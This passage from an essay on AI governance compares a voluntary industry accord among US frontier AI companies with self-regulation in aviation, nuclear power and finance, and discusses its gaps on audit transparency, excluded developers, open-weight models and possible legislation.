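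Amodei prefers aviation as a model. Its regulator, the FAA, is strong but lets manufacturers' employees carry out many certification checks on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information about the system and that some employees doing the FAA's checks had failed to pass on concerns. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the employees who did these checks reported perceiving undue pressure.

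The FAA kept the authority to ground the aircraft but used it only after the second crash. The 20-month grounding cost Boeing far more than any fine. People who depend on a company for their pay will find it hard to delay its most important product, however well they understand it. For AI, this applies to the second and third layers of the accord as much as to any future regulator.

### What made promises hold

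Across these cases, companies kept their promises better when breaking them threatened their business, when someone who could act on the results saw them, and when a regulator could step in. The table shows whether the American arrangements meet these conditions.

| Arrangement | Does exclusion hurt? | Who sees the results? | Regulator in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Little | The public saw emissions, but not compliance with the codes | Not linked to the programme |
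| INPO | Yes, through insurance | Other operators and the insurer | Yes, it can close a plant |
| FINRA | Yes, an expelled firm cannot deal with the public | The public sees disciplinary records | Yes, the SEC |
| Aircraft checks by company staff | Yes, the FAA can withdraw the authority | The FAA | Yes, it can ground aircraft |
| Frontier Model Forum | Little | No results to report | No |
| Proposed AI standards body | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
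| Joint Commitment | No, it has no procedure for exclusion | The company's own directors | Only indirectly |

"Only indirectly" refers to the export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June. The companies know that Washington can take a model off the market, so they have a reason to keep the administration happy. But this threat has no connection to the accord. A signatory with an excellent audit could still receive an export-control letter, whereas a nuclear operator with good grades pays less for insurance.

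The easiest way to improve the accord would be for auditors to publish a short verdict on each new model before its release. Every company could then see whether its rivals had tested, which the repeated version of the laboratory game requires. Under the current accord, each company will learn that the others have hired auditors but not what the auditors found.

### Developers outside the club

No Chinese company signed the accord, and the talks on a standards body involve only three American companies. At the G7 summit in June, the laboratories' leaders called for an American-led coalition on standards. Amodei said there that cooperation on access to frontier models should exclude China, according to a source in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents,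 but Trump played down further cooperation, asking why he would "want to do anything" when "we're leading."

Smaller American developers are also left out, and they cannot prepare for a federal testing framework they are not allowed to read. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they were unhappy about this secrecy, and that the largest companies had discussed the framework's terms at the White House.

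Open-weight models make promises hard to keep even for companies that signed. The first layer calls for developers to monitor their models during deployment, but Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, and developers cannot monitor downloaded copies. The four layers do not distinguish between open and closed models, so it is unclear what the two companies have promised for those copies. They could reasonably respond by testing more strictly before they publish.

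The signatories could put pressure on outsiders by agreeing to refuse business to any company that had not joined. Among the signatories, Nvidia sells the chips that most developers need and Google rents out computing power, so exclusion would start to harm outsiders. The agreement would also look like a group boycott, one of the older offences in antitrust law, and it would give Chinese developers another reason to use domestic chips.

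A law could reach further. If the United States required every model on its market to pass a test, foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to comply. Kahn compares this to medicines, where many countries' regulators rely on the American one. Other governments might welcome such a law. New Vision reported that on 21 September a group of over 20 states, including Canada and Germany, asked for compulsory tests and outside reviews of frontier models. The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not sign. But an American law would not cover a model that a foreign state built for its own army, and it could do little about model weights that anyone can download from abroad.
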